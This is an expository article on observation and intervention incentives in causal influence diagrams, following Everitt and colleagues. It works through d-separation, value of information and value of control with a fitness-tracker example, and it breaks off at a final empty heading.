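# Observation Incentives and Intervention Incentives: When an Agent Wants to See a Variable, Change It, Both or Neither

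## Decision problems drawn as causal diagrams

An agent is anything that chooses among options to make the expected value of some quantity, its utility, as high as possible. It has an observation incentive for a variable if seeing the variable before choosing would raise the best expected utility it can reach, and an intervention incentive if being able to change the variable would do so. Often an agent has both incentives for a variable or neither, but it can have just one. Someone deciding whether to go sailing may want to read a barometer but have no wish to move its needle, because the reading is evidence about the weather and moving the needle doesn't change the weather.

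Decision analysts have long studied observation incentives and intervention incentives under the names value of information and value of control. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind paired them under their present names in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). They wanted to predict what a machine learning system would try to find out and influence. They draw the decision problem as a graph and use its arrows to identify the possible incentives.

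### Seeing and doing

In this example, air pressure is low on 20 days out of 100, and a perfect barometer reads "low" on exactly those days. Storms come on 15 of those 20 days and on 5 of the other 80. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 15/20 = 0.75. If the needle is instead glued to "low" every morning, storms still come on 20 days in 100, so the probability of a storm is 0.2.

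The first number is an ordinary conditional probability, P(storm | reading = low). The second is written P(storm | do(reading = low)), in notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the difference as follows. An observed value came about in the normal way, so it is evidence about its causes and their other effects. An intervention overrides the normal causes. On the graph, this amounts to erasing every arrow that points into the variable, so its value is no longer evidence about anything upstream, but its downstream effects remain.

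Observational data alone generally doesn't determine the direction of the arrows in a causal diagram. *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018) gives the example of the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The gauge reading and the boiler pressure rise and fall together, and more than one causal diagram fits that pattern. The modeller supplies the knowledge that the pressure moves the needle, not the other way round.

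Gluing the needle is a *hard intervention*, which forces a variable to one fixed value regardless of its causes. Accidents can have the same effect. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weather reporter that learns that an anemometer, or wind gauge, has jammed and now always shows "no wind". A capable reporter stops relying on the gauge and uses the other measurements, or how windy it already expected the place to be.

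A *soft intervention* replaces the rule by which a variable depends on its causes, and the new rule may still use those causes. Recalibrating the barometer is a soft intervention. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) contrasts knocking a gene out entirely, which is hard, with silencing it, which is soft. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, describe both kinds for experimenters, since assigning values at random is sometimes impossible or unethical.

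On this definition, a hard intervention is a soft one whose new rule ignores the variable's causes and always returns the same value, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) states formally. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) instead uses "soft" only for interventions that leave the original causes with some influence, and under that narrower definition neither kind includes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the narrower kind: regular cash payments to parolees, whose income still depends on savings, job training and help from family. Everitt and colleagues use the broad definition, which suits questions about control better because an agent with full control of a variable could choose any rule for it, constant or not. This matters for instruments such as barometers, because fixing a barometer's reading at some value doesn't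 make it more useful, but improving the mechanism that produces the reading might.

### The causal influence diagram

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis. Howard and Matheson introduced them in *Influence Diagrams*, a 1981 technical report that the journal *Decision Analysis* published in 2005 (Howard and Matheson, 2005). Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recalls that readers had to track down the report before then.

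A *causal influence diagram* is an influence diagram in which every arrow stands for causal influence. Its arrows form no cycles, and it has three kinds of nodes. Decision nodes (squares) are the agent's choices, utility nodes (diamonds or octagons) are numbers whose sum the agent wants to maximize, and chance nodes (circles) are all other variables. Arrows into a decision node, usually drawn as dotted lines, are called *information links* and show what the agent sees before it chooses. A variable without such a link may still affect the outcome, but the agent can at best guess its value. Friedl and colleagues call such a variable latent.

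Everitt and colleagues use a running example of a system that recommends a calorie intake, with the user's fitness as its utility. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, but the system has only a step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, arrows run from activity to both step count and fitness, and from calorie intake to fitness. An information link runs from the step count to the calorie decision. Later versions add the tracker's firmware, which also influences the step count, and an estimate of walking distance that depends only on the step count.

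The arrows have to be causal for questions about control, but not for questions about information. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) points out that its results on the value of information hold for influence diagrams without a causal reading. If we reverse the arrow between air pressure and a barometer's needle, the diagram still predicts storms from readings, but it also implies that gluing the needle to "fair" prevents them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives modellers a test under which a path of forward arrows should lead from X to Y if and only if an outside intervention on X could affect Y.

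Every chance node and utility node comes with a probability rule, which gives its distribution for each setting of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). A decision node comes with no rule, because the agent supplies it. A *policy*, written π, gives the agent's choice for each thing it might observe, or the probabilities of its choices if it randomises. Once a policy fills the gap, all the variables have a joint distribution, and the policy has an *expected utility*:

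V(π) = E[sum of the utility nodes | π].

An *optimal policy* maximizes V(π), and V\* is that maximum value. Because the decision node has no rule, an analyst can add or delete an information link without changing any probability in the model, then compare V\* before and after.

### Which variables carry news of which

The graph alone often shows whether one variable can be informative about another. The test is *d-separation*, which involves checking each variable in the middle of every path between the two. A path may run along arrows or against them, so the arrows at a middle variable can form three patterns.

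A chain has the form X → M → Y, and knowing the middle variable M closes the path between X and Y. In the chain activity → step count → distance estimate, the estimate is informative about activity only to someone who hasn't seen the step count.

The barometer example is a fork, X ← M → Y, because low air pressure (M) causes both the falling needle (X) and the storm (Y). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes the example from Jeffrey (1969). Knowing M closes the path here too, so anyone who knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the needle.

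Colliders, X → M ← Y, behave the opposite way. Everitt and colleagues borrow an example from Pearl, in which either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, so the path between them is closed until someone learns that the alarm is ringing. News of an earthquake then makes a burglar less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. A call from the security company, which is an effect of the alarm, also opens the path.

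Let Z be a set of variables whose values are known. A path is active given Z if no middle variable of a chain or fork on the path is in Z, and every collider on the path is in Z or has a direct or indirect effect in Z. Two variables are d-connected given Z if an active path joins them, and d-separated otherwise.

### Markov decision processes

Many decision problems unfold in steps, and the usual model for them is the *Markov decision process*. At each step t, the agent sees the environment's state Sₜ and takes an action Aₜ. The next state Sₜ₊₁ is drawn from a probability distribution given by the transition function T(Sₜ, Aₜ). Each state brings a reward Rₜ, and the agent wants the sum of the rewards to be large. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

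Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, draw a one-step decision process. The state S₁ and the action A₁ both have arrows to the next state S₂, S₂ has an arrow to the reward R₂, and an information link runs from S₁ to A₁. Longer processes repeat this pattern. The paper also has a simpler diagram, of a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse decides to go left or right, may slip and end up on the other side, and gets cheese or doesn't.

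Everitt and colleagues' diagram of the full process gives each action an information link from the current state only. Links from past states would also be accurate, but an optimal policy doesn't need them. The agent already knows S₂ when it chooses A₂, which blocks the path S₁ → S₂ → S₃, so also knowing S₁ would not help it predict S₃.

All this assumes that the agent knows the transition function. If it doesn't, the modeller adds an unobserved node Θ for the unknown part, with arrows into the states that depend on it. This creates a second path, S₁ → S₂ ← Θ → S₃. Because S₂ is a collider on this path and the agent knows its value, the path is active, and past states become worth remembering as evidence about how the environment works. Past observations can also be worth remembering when the agent only partially observes each state, because they help it infer the current one.

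### The fitness tracker with numbers

The calorie recommender has no probabilities attached in the original paper. The following ones are simple enough to check by hand.

| Variable | Kind | Arrows from | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | chance | none | active or inactive, probability 1/2 each |
| Firmware | chance | none | good or bad, probability 1/2 each |
| Step count | chance | activity, firmware | reports activity correctly with probability 0.9 under good firmware, 0.7 under bad |
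| Distance estimate | chance | step count | a noisy function of the step count |
| Calories | decision | step count, firmware, distance estimate (information links) | high or low, as the policy directs |
| Fitness | utility | activity, calories | 1 if the calories match the activity, plus 1 if the person is active |

High calories match an active person and low calories an inactive one. The step count has just two readings, "active" and "inactive".

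Consider the policy that follows the step count: recommend high calories if it reads "active" and low if it reads "inactive". The recommendation is right whenever the reading is right, which happens with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.8. The person is active half the time, which adds 0.5 on average, and nothing the system recommends alters that part. So

V = 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3.

A system that always recommends high calories gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and one that does the opposite of what the reading indicates gets 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

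No policy does better than 1.3. Activity and inactivity start out equally likely, so a step count reading of "active" is correct with probability 0.9 if the firmware is good and 0.7 if it is bad, and the same holds for "inactive". The distance estimate doesn't change these probabilities, because its only path to activity runs through the step count, which the system already sees. Following the step count therefore always picks the option more likely to match the person's activity, so V\* = 1.3.

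### What a graph permits and what a model has

The firmware version doesn't affect the best recommendation either, but for a different reason, which bears on how much anyone can tell from a diagram. A graph specifies only which variables influence which, and a model is a graph together with the numbers. To mark this difference, Everitt and colleagues write in their 2021 paper that a graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it.

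If two variables are d-separated, they are independent in every model with that graph. If they are d-connected, they are dependent for some choice of parameter values, but not necessarily for all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how d-connected variables can be independent when one influences the other along two routes and the two effects exactly cancel. In linear models, the parameter values that produce this cancellation have measure zero, so values picked at random would almost surely avoid them.

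The step count is a collider between firmware and activity, and the system sees it, so the path firmware → step count ← activity → fitness is active. The graph therefore allows the firmware version to matter to the recommendation. The two causes do become dependent with these numbers. If the tracker reads "active" and the person was really inactive, the probability that the firmware is bad rises from 1/2 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 3/4. But the firmware version doesn't change the best recommendation, because following the reading is best whether its accuracy is 0.9 or 0.7. If the 0.7 were 0.3, the version would matter a great deal, because the best policy would do the opposite of the reading whenever the firmware is bad.

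If accuracy is 0.9 with the good firmware, the best policy stays the same for any accuracy above one half with the bad firmware, so the result holds across a whole range of models. In their first paper, Everitt and colleagues concede that graphical tests can overestimate incentives. They suggest that Christopher Meek's 1995 theorem that almost all distributions show the dependences their graph permits could likely be adapted to incentives. The tracker is a counterexample to the direct adaptation, because any small change in the evidence shifts the probabilities, but the choice between high and low changes only when a probability crosses one half. Everitt and colleagues allow for this gap in 2021. They note that d-connection does not settle whether the best attainable utility changes, so their proof constructs a particular model in which it does.

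## When observing a variable has value

Howard defined the value of information in 1966. His idea was to solve a decision problem twice, once for an agent that sees a certain variable before it chooses and once for an agent that doesn't, and to compare the best that each can do. Everitt and colleagues put this into the language of diagrams in 2019. For a variable X and a decision D,

value of information of X = V\*(with the link X → D) − V\*(without the link X → D),

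and the agent has an observation incentive for X if the result is above zero. Only the link and the agent's best policy differ between the two cases.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate the comparison with Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He can read a weather forecast and see whether his newspaper has come. The forecast has value because it lets him water less when rain is likely, and the newspaper has none. If he runs the sprinkler every morning regardless, the forecast doesn't help him, but its value of information is still positive because V\* depends on the best policy available to him, even if he doesn't follow it.

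When an agent acts alone, the value of observing a variable can't be negative, because the agent can ignore what it sees. But it can be negative when other agents know what the agent has seen and react to it. The definition assumes that the act of observing has no effect on utility and reveals the variable exactly. If the act itself lowers utility, the value is the largest loss worth accepting. An inexact reading is a separate variable in the diagram, like the step count in the fitness tracker example.

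### Values in the fitness tracker example

The calorie recommender sees the step count, the firmware version and the distance estimate, and its best policy earns 1.3. If it could also see physical activity, it would always recommend the right calories and earn 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Observing activity therefore has a value of 0.2.

The distance estimate and the firmware version each have a value of 0, because the best policy follows the step count and uses neither.

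The value of seeing the step count depends on whether the system also sees the distance estimate. With neither, the system can only guess and earns 1.0, so the step count adds 0.3. But a system that loses the step count and keeps the distance estimate can follow the estimate instead. Suppose the estimate agrees with the step count nine times in ten. It then matches the person's activity with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the system earns 1.24 and the step count is worth only 0.06. The figure of 0.3 applies once someone has deleted the link from the distance estimate, which doesn't reduce the system's earnings as long as it still sees the step count.

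| Variable | V\* if the system sees it | V\* if it doesn't | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Step count (no link from the distance estimate) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Distance estimate | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Firmware version | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |

The value of observing a variable depends on what else the agent sees, and a second observation can raise that value or lower it. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 1998) describes a contest in which someone flips two fair coins and awards a prize if they match. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of a match at one half, while seeing both reveals whether they match. If an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether the coins match, observing the first coin adds nothing to its expected reward when it sees only that coin, but adds 0.5 when it also sees the second.

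### Variables that the decision affects

The definition covers only variables that don't descend from the decision. Fitness descends from the calorie decision, so a link from fitness back to that decision would create a loop. The system would need to know the person's fitness before choosing the calories, but the calories help determine that fitness, so no order of events fits the diagram. Everitt and colleagues therefore don't ask whether the system has an incentive to observe fitness.

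The system might sensibly want to know in advance what fitness each recommendation would lead to. This is a fact about the person that holds before the decision, and in this model, knowing it amounts to knowing whether the person is active. An agent can also observe the effects of an earlier decision before making a later one without creating a loop.

### The graphical test

Often nobody has the numbers, but the graph alone can rule out an observation incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph permits one for X if and only if

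X is d-connected to U ∩ Desc(D), given {D} ∪ Pa(D) ∖ {X}.

Here U is the set of utility nodes, Desc(D) is the set of variables downstream of the decision, and Pa(D) is the set of variables the agent sees. X must be informative about some utility node that the decision can affect, even after the agent accounts for its decision and its other observations. An observation that meets this condition is a *requisite observation*.

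The test leaves out utility nodes that aren't downstream of the decision because learning their values can't help the agent choose. Suppose the point for being active had its own utility node, with an arrow from activity only. Observing that node would help the system predict its score but not raise it.

The decision is included among the known variables to block the path newspaper → sprinkler → grass. If that path were active, the newspaper would pass the test merely because Mr Jones could react to it.

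In practice the test is a search through the graph. Shachter pictures it as a ball that bounces from node to node, hence the name Bayes-ball. It goes like this:

1. Follow the arrows forward from the decision to find the utility nodes it can affect.
2. Mark the decision and everything the agent sees, and from here on ignore the information links.
3. From each of those utility nodes, step backward to its parents.
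4. From an unmarked node, continue to its children. If you arrived from a child, continue to its parents too.
5. At a marked node, stop if you arrived from a child. If you arrived from a parent, turn back to all of its parents.
6. Finish when there is no arrow left to cross in a new direction.

Every variable the search reaches passes the test, unless it is the decision or downstream of the decision. The turn in step 5 handles colliders, where knowing an effect connects its causes.

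In the tracker diagram, fitness is the only utility node, and the decision affects it. Calories, step count, firmware and distance estimate are marked. The search steps backward from fitness to calories and activity. It stops at calories, which is marked, but continues forward from activity, which is unmarked, to the step count. The step count is marked and was reached from a parent, so the search turns back to both its parents, activity and firmware. Firmware is marked and was reached from a child, so the search stops there.

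The search reached activity, the step count and firmware. It did not reach the distance estimate, because the only arrow into the estimate comes from the step count, where the search turned back. It would also have reached a hidden effect of activity, such as dirty gym clothes, if the diagram had included one.

One search covers all the variables, and it crosses each arrow at most once in each direction, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Shachter adds that the modeller needs no numbers for any variable the search doesn't reach. For example, the modeller can choose the best calorie policy without knowing how noisy the distance estimate is.

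### Why a variable that fails has no value

A test of this kind is *sound* if every variable that fails it has zero value in every model with that graph. The proof is short. Suppose X fails, and hold fixed everything else that the agent sees, written pa′. D-separation then guarantees that for any option d and any two values x and x′ of X,

E[utility | d, pa′, x] = E[utility | d, pa′, x′],

where "utility" is the sum of the utility nodes downstream of the decision. So whichever option is best when X = x is also best when X = x′. The agent can choose that option whenever it sees pa′, without looking at X. Repeating this for every possible pa′ gives a policy that never uses X and does as well as any policy that uses it. The other utility nodes make no difference, because no choice affects them.

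It is less obvious that an agent can give up several such observations at once. Suppose the calorie system has two displays that copy the same hidden sensor, and the sensor is right 80% of the time. Each display has a value of 0 as long as the other remains, but losing both lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.3.

The graphical test avoids this mistake. Each display is d-connected to fitness through the hidden sensor even when the system knows what the other display shows, so the test doesn't justify removing either. Everitt and colleagues (2021) show that, in general, if X is d-separated from the utility given Y, and Y is d-separated from it given X, then X and Y together are d-separated from it. But two links can each have zero value in a particular model and still have value together, so an analyst who deletes links because their computed value is 0 has to recompute the remaining values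 after each deletion.

### Why dependence is not enough

The test is *complete* if, for every variable that passes, observing it has positive value in at least one model with that graph. D-connection guarantees a model in which the utility depends on X, but this doesn't prove completeness, because utility can depend on X without X being worth observing. For example, X might reveal whether an investment pays 5 for certain or pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. The distribution of the payment then depends on X, but the expected payment is 5 either way.

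Expected utility can change without changing which option is best. For example, the firmware version affects the system's expected utility but not what it should recommend.

Everitt and colleagues therefore construct a model in which seeing X raises the best expected utility. Their construction can be applied to the path firmware → step count ← activity → fitness. Firmware and activity are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the step count is their product. The step count therefore equals activity when the firmware is good (+1) and has the opposite sign when it is bad (−1). The decision is also +1 or −1, and the utility is activity × decision, which is 1 when the two match and −1 when they differ.

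The step count shows only whether firmware and activity have the same sign. It carries no information about activity on its own, so a system that sees nothing else earns 0 on average under every policy. A system that also sees the firmware version can multiply the two numbers to recover activity, and it always earns 1. The contest with two coins works the same way.

Longer paths may contain several colliders. The general construction uses a row of independent fair coins S₀, S₁, …, Sₘ with values +1 and −1. X reveals S₀, the utility is Sₘ × D, and for each neighbouring pair of coins the agent sees the product Oᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ × Sᵢ. An agent that sees X can multiply everything together:

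X × O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₘ = S₀ × (S₀S₁) × (S₁S₂) × … × (Sₘ₋₁Sₘ) = Sₘ,

because every coin except Sₘ appears twice, and the square of +1 or −1 is 1. It sets D to this number and earns 1 every time. An agent that doesn't see X knows where the signs change along the row, but any row of coins is exactly as likely as the same row with all the signs flipped. Sₘ is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the agent earns 0 on average whatever it does. The value of X in this model is 1.

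Completeness means that nobody can improve the test without using more than the graph. A variable that passes may still be worth little or nothing. With the ordinary tracker numbers, for example, the firmware version passes but is worth 0. If the bad firmware's accuracy were 0.3, a system that knew the version would still earn 1.3 and one that didn't would earn 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so knowing the version would be worth 0.2.

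The value of observing a variable can also be positive but very small. In *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001), Lauritzen and Nilsson describe a pig breeder who gets an imperfect test for a disease each month and decides whether to pay for an injection. The best strategy uses earlier results as evidence about the pig's health. With full records of tests and treatments, it earns an average of 729 Danish kroner per pig. The best strategy they report for a breeder who knows only the current month's result earns 727, so the records are worth at most about 2 kroner.

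### How the test developed

Early work on the test was mainly meant to solve influence diagrams faster, not to study incentives. A policy needs a choice for every combination of observations, so each additional yes-or-no observation doubles its length. *A Note about Redundancy in Influence Diagrams* (Fagiuoli and Zaffalon, 1998) gave a graphical criterion for finding and removing the redundant parts of a diagram. The criterion allowed for several decisions but only one utility node.

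Shachter's algorithm, which appeared in the same year, handles a series of decisions by starting with the last and working backward. Nielsen and Jensen (1999), in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, found a diagram with several decisions in which the algorithm marks an observation as requisite even though the best choice never depends on it. This can happen because an observation can change how much utility the agent should expect without changing which choice is best.

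Shachter had noticed a case of this, in which someone designing an experiment will learn the true state of affairs before acting on the results anyway. Past records are evidence about how well things will turn out, but they have no bearing on which design to choose if the cost of the experiment and the later benefit are added together.

Nielsen and Jensen also tried to prove completeness. They call a variable "required" if the best decision depends on it in at least one model. They infer that X is required directly from the premise that X changes the probabilities of the variables that determine utility, and they generalise from worked examples. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues credited Nielsen and Jensen with a completeness proof, though they were unsure whether "required" always meant the same as "requisite". By 2021 Everitt and colleagues had decided that the proof fails, because a change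 in probabilities need not change expected utility.

They also object that Nielsen and Jensen's condition, taken literally, counts X itself among the variables already known. Even the step count would then fail the condition, since observing a value you already know tells you nothing new. This looks like a slip that a reader can easily fix, whereas the move from dependence to expected utility is a real gap in the argument.

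Later work uses Lauritzen and Nilsson's definition of a nonrequisite observation. They proved that an agent loses nothing by ignoring such observations, even if it forgets what it saw earlier. They also proved that deleting nonrequisite links one at a time produces the same final diagram in any order, so each diagram has only one reduced graph. The test for intervention incentives uses this graph. They did not prove that the criterion is complete.

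Everitt and his co-authors posted their proof in 2019 and published a revised one in 2021, calling it the first correct proof. In 2020, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim independently proved the same result, as did Lee and Bareinboim.

### Wanting to know something hidden

Earlier authors mostly asked which available observations an agent can ignore. Everitt and colleagues are just as interested in variables the agent can't see. They expect an incentive to observe such a variable to affect how the agent uses the information it has. Physical activity passes the test, so a system with access to it might do better. The recommender can't observe activity, so it infers it imperfectly from the step count.

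If the diagram only approximates the real situation, the agent may also find a way to observe the variable. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards and a company that orders an extra market analysis.

The tracker's numbers fit this account. Seeing activity would be worth 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 to a system with no observations. The step count provides 0.3 of that by letting the system guess activity correctly 80% of the time, and direct access would add the other 0.2.

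However, the value of observing a hidden variable measures only what the agent has failed to infer. If the step count were perfectly accurate, the system would know exactly who was active, so seeing activity directly would be worth 0. If there were no tracker, seeing activity would be worth 0.5, but the system would have nothing to infer it from. A positive value is therefore a reason to suspect that an agent will look for substitutes, but it doesn't show that the agent has found any. In their account of Mr Jones, Everitt and colleagues say it is still an open question exactly when a system has an incentive to use one variable as a proxy for another.

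### The Berkeley admissions example

What a decision maker is trying to infer matters in disputes about discrimination. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell reported in 1975 that the University of California, Berkeley, had admitted a larger share of male applicants than of female applicants. The difference arose because women applied to more competitive departments. Pearl argued that this was not discrimination, since gender influenced admission only through the applicant's choice of department.

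Everitt and colleagues point out that Pearl's argument depends on an assumption about why the university considers department choice. The university might do so to fit the right number of students into each department, or to keep women out by admitting fewer people to the departments that women prefer. The causal path from gender to admission is the same in both cases. In one existing approach, an analyst labels such paths as fair or unfair. Everitt and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the university has an observation incentive for gender.

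Suppose that half of all applicants choose department A, which is full, and the other half choose department B, which has room for all of them. Women make up 80% of the applicants to A and 20% of the applicants to B. Two universities reject everyone who applies to A and admit everyone who applies to B, so each admits 80% of the men and 20% of the women.

One university wants to fill its places, and scores 1 for each applicant it admits to a department with room or turns away from a full one. It sees which department each applicant chose and always scores 1, so knowing the applicant's gender would add nothing. In the diagram, the path gender → department choice → utility is closed because the university knows the department. Another university wants to admit men, and scores 1 for each man it admits and each woman it rejects. It scores 0.8 on average when it sees the department but not gender,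 and would score 1 if it saw gender, so observing gender has a value of 0.2. In this university's diagram, an arrow runs directly from gender to utility, and observing the department doesn't close that path.

Whether gender passes the test at the university that fills places depends on the rest of the diagram. In Everitt and colleagues' example, both universities also want students who perform well. If gender were informative about performance through a path that department choice doesn't block, it would pass the test at this university too, even though the university doesn't want to favour men.

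The more serious difficulty is that the two universities make identical decisions, so an outsider can't tell from the admissions records which is which. Everitt and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to find out a university's objectives, and compare this with the difficulty of labelling paths correctly. They reply that people who train a machine learning system do know what objective it optimizes and what information it has.

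This reply helps developers and any regulator who can inspect their work, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant. A written objective doesn't always settle the question either. If developers train a system to reproduce past admissions decisions made by committees that considered gender, then gender influences what the system has to predict. The system may then gain from knowing gender, even though the developers asked only for accuracy.

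## When changing a variable has value

Seeing a variable helps an agent fit its decision to the world as it is. Decision analysts also ask how much better the agent would do if it could change the variable. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, imagine a wizard who, for a fee, gives an uncertain variable whatever probability distribution suits the client best. The value of control is the largest fee the client should be willing to pay.

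Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), which presented an algorithm for finding the best policy directly from a diagram, and to a 1990 chapter by James Matheson. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (Matheson and Matheson, 2005) later treated information and control as two kinds of intervention that each change the structure of the original problem.

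In place of the wizard, Everitt and colleagues use a soft intervention. The agent picks a new rule g for the variable X and a policy π to go with it. The new rule may use only the variables that already have arrows into X, and every other rule stays the same. Then

value of control of X = max over π and g of E[U | π, g] − max over π of E[U | π],

where U is the sum of the utility nodes. The second term is V\*, the best the agent can do without any change. The agent has an intervention incentive for X if the difference is above zero.

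The value of changing X can't be negative, because the agent can choose the rule that X already follows. Unlike the value of information, it is also defined for variables downstream of the decision, such as fitness, because a new rule adds no arrows to the diagram and so can't create a loop.

Everitt and colleagues preferred "intervention incentive" to "control incentive" in 2019 because "intervention" suggests a change from outside the model. An engineer might benefit from weaker gravity but cannot weaken it. A separate test determines whether an agent's own decision can influence a variable.

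### Control in the fitness tracker example

The calorie recommender's best policy earns 1.3, made up of 0.8 for matching calories to activity and 0.5 because the person is active half the time.

If the system could choose the rule for physical activity, it would make the person always active and always recommend high calories. That earns 1 + 1 = 2.0, so controlling activity is worth 0.7. Of this, 0.5 comes from the extra activity and 0.2 from no longer having to guess. A system scored only on the match between calories and activity would still gain the 0.2, and making everyone inactive would work as well as making everyone active.

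The step count depends on activity and firmware, which have four possible combinations of values. A rule without randomness assigns one of two readings to each combination, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such rules. One of the best rules reports activity correctly under either firmware. The rule that always reports the opposite is equally good, because the system can reverse the reading. With either rule, the recommendation is right every time and the system earns 1.5, so controlling the step count is worth 0.2.

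Making the firmware always good raises the tracker's average accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9, so the change has a value of 0.1. No new rule for the distance estimate helps, because the estimate can use only the step count, which the system already observes.

| Variable | Best new rule | V\* under that rule | Value of control | Value of the best fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | always active | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
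| Step count | always matches activity | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Firmware | always good | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Distance estimate | none helps | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

### Forcing a value and choosing a rule

The last column gives what Shachter and Heckerman call the *value of do*, the most an agent should pay to force a variable to its best fixed value. They prove that it equals the value of control for any variable with no causes in the diagram, such as activity and firmware. A rule with no inputs can only set a fixed value or draw one at random, and drawing at random can't beat setting the best value.

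The step count does have causes, and here the two values differ. If someone forces the reading to "active", the system learns nothing from it, and the distance estimate becomes useless too, because it depends only on the step count. The system can only guess and gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, a loss of 0.3. Forcing the reading to "inactive" leads to the same loss. An agent that may decline both interventions will do so, so the value of do is 0.

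Forcing the reading does more damage than hiding it, which costs only 0.06 when the system can fall back on the distance estimate.

Shachter and Heckerman give the example of a firm that must choose its inventory after seeing a demand forecast but before knowing demand. The firm would pay for a better forecast. Forcing the forecast to "highest demand" would tell it nothing about real demand. If the forecast can take as many values as demand can, the best possible forecast reveals demand exactly, so controlling the forecast is worth as much as observing demand. Likewise, controlling the tracker's step count is worth 0.2, the same as seeing activity.

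Real firms usually have to choose among imperfect forecasts at different prices. Matheson and Matheson warn that a perfect intervention can be worth a lot when a somewhat imperfect one is worth little, so an analyst who computes only the first value may give bad advice. They therefore grade interventions by quality from 0 to 1. For the calorie system, a replacement sensor that is right 75% of the time would be worth nothing, because the present one is right 80% of the time.

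A fire alarm example in the textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* has the same pattern. The agent decides whether to call for help and can first check for smoke, with a utility penalty for checking. Its best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. If the agent has to make or prevent smoke without knowing whether there is a fire, this falls to −23.2, because smoke no longer indicates fire. If it can see whether there is a fire when it makes or prevents smoke, its expected utility rises to −2.0.

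That last figure depends on the textbook's definition of control, which turns smoke into an extra decision. The agent remembers at later decisions whatever it saw at this one, so it knows about the fire when it decides whether to call. The textbook attributes the gain to this knowledge. With a soft intervention, the agent gains no such memory. It fixes a rule for the variable in advance, and when it makes its decision, it sees only the variables with information links into that decision.

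### The reduced graph and the test

The graph alone can again rule an incentive out. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph permits an intervention incentive for X if and only if the *reduced graph* contains a directed path from X to a utility node. A directed path follows every arrow forward, and it may pass through the decision. The test goes like this:

1. Check each of the agent's observations with the d-connection test, to see whether it is requisite.
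2. Delete the information links from those that are not. The result is the reduced graph.
3. Start at every utility node and walk backward along the arrows as far as possible.

Every variable on the way passes, except the decision itself. The utility nodes also pass.

In the tracker diagram, the distance estimate is the only non-requisite observation, so its link to the calorie decision is removed. Following the arrows backward from fitness then leads to calories and activity, and from calories to the step count and the firmware. It can't lead to the distance estimate, because that variable no longer has any outgoing arrows.

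If the analyst skipped the deletion, the estimate would wrongly pass the test because of the path distance estimate → calories → fitness. A system that followed the estimate would transmit changes along this path, but there is a best policy that ignores the estimate, and no change to the estimate can lift the system above what that policy achieves. Mr Jones's newspaper would also wrongly pass, through newspaper → sprinkler → grass. Shachter's 1986 paper already required a directed path to a utility node, but in the full diagram, so both variables meet its condition. Everitt and colleagues knew of no stricter condition before their own.

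The links to delete are those that the graph rules out, not those whose value happens to be 0 in a particular model. If the step count is stuck on "active", seeing it is worth 0, but repairing it so that it tracks activity perfectly would raise the system's earnings from 1.0 to 1.5. An analyst who had deleted the link because of the 0 would miss this gain.

### Proof of the test

Suppose the reduced graph has no directed path from X to a utility node, and let g be any new rule for X. The new rule adds no arrows, so every observation that was non-requisite stays non-requisite. An agent can ignore all such observations together without loss, so some policy π̃ that uses only requisite observations is optimal under g.

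With π̃ in place, no effect of X can get through the decision by way of an ignored observation, and the reduced graph offers no other route. Changing the rule for X therefore leaves expected utility where it was. And π̃ was open to the agent all along, so it can't earn more than V\* in the original model. In symbols,

max over π of E[U | π, g] = E[U | π̃, g] = E[U | π̃] ≤ V\*.

This holds for every g, so controlling X is worth nothing.

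The test is also complete, because for every variable X that passes, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which controlling X has positive value. If the path avoids the decision, X is 0 in their model unless the agent changes it, and each later variable on the path copies the one before it, so the utility at the end is also 0. An agent that sets X to 1 raises the utility to 1.

If the path runs through the decision, the model is a variant of the one that proves completeness for observations, in which the step count is the product of firmware and activity. The firmware is now always 0 instead of +1 or −1, so the step count is also always 0 and the system earns 0 on average whatever it does. Setting the firmware to 1 makes the step count equal to activity, and the system earns 1 every time.

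### Direct and indirect incentives

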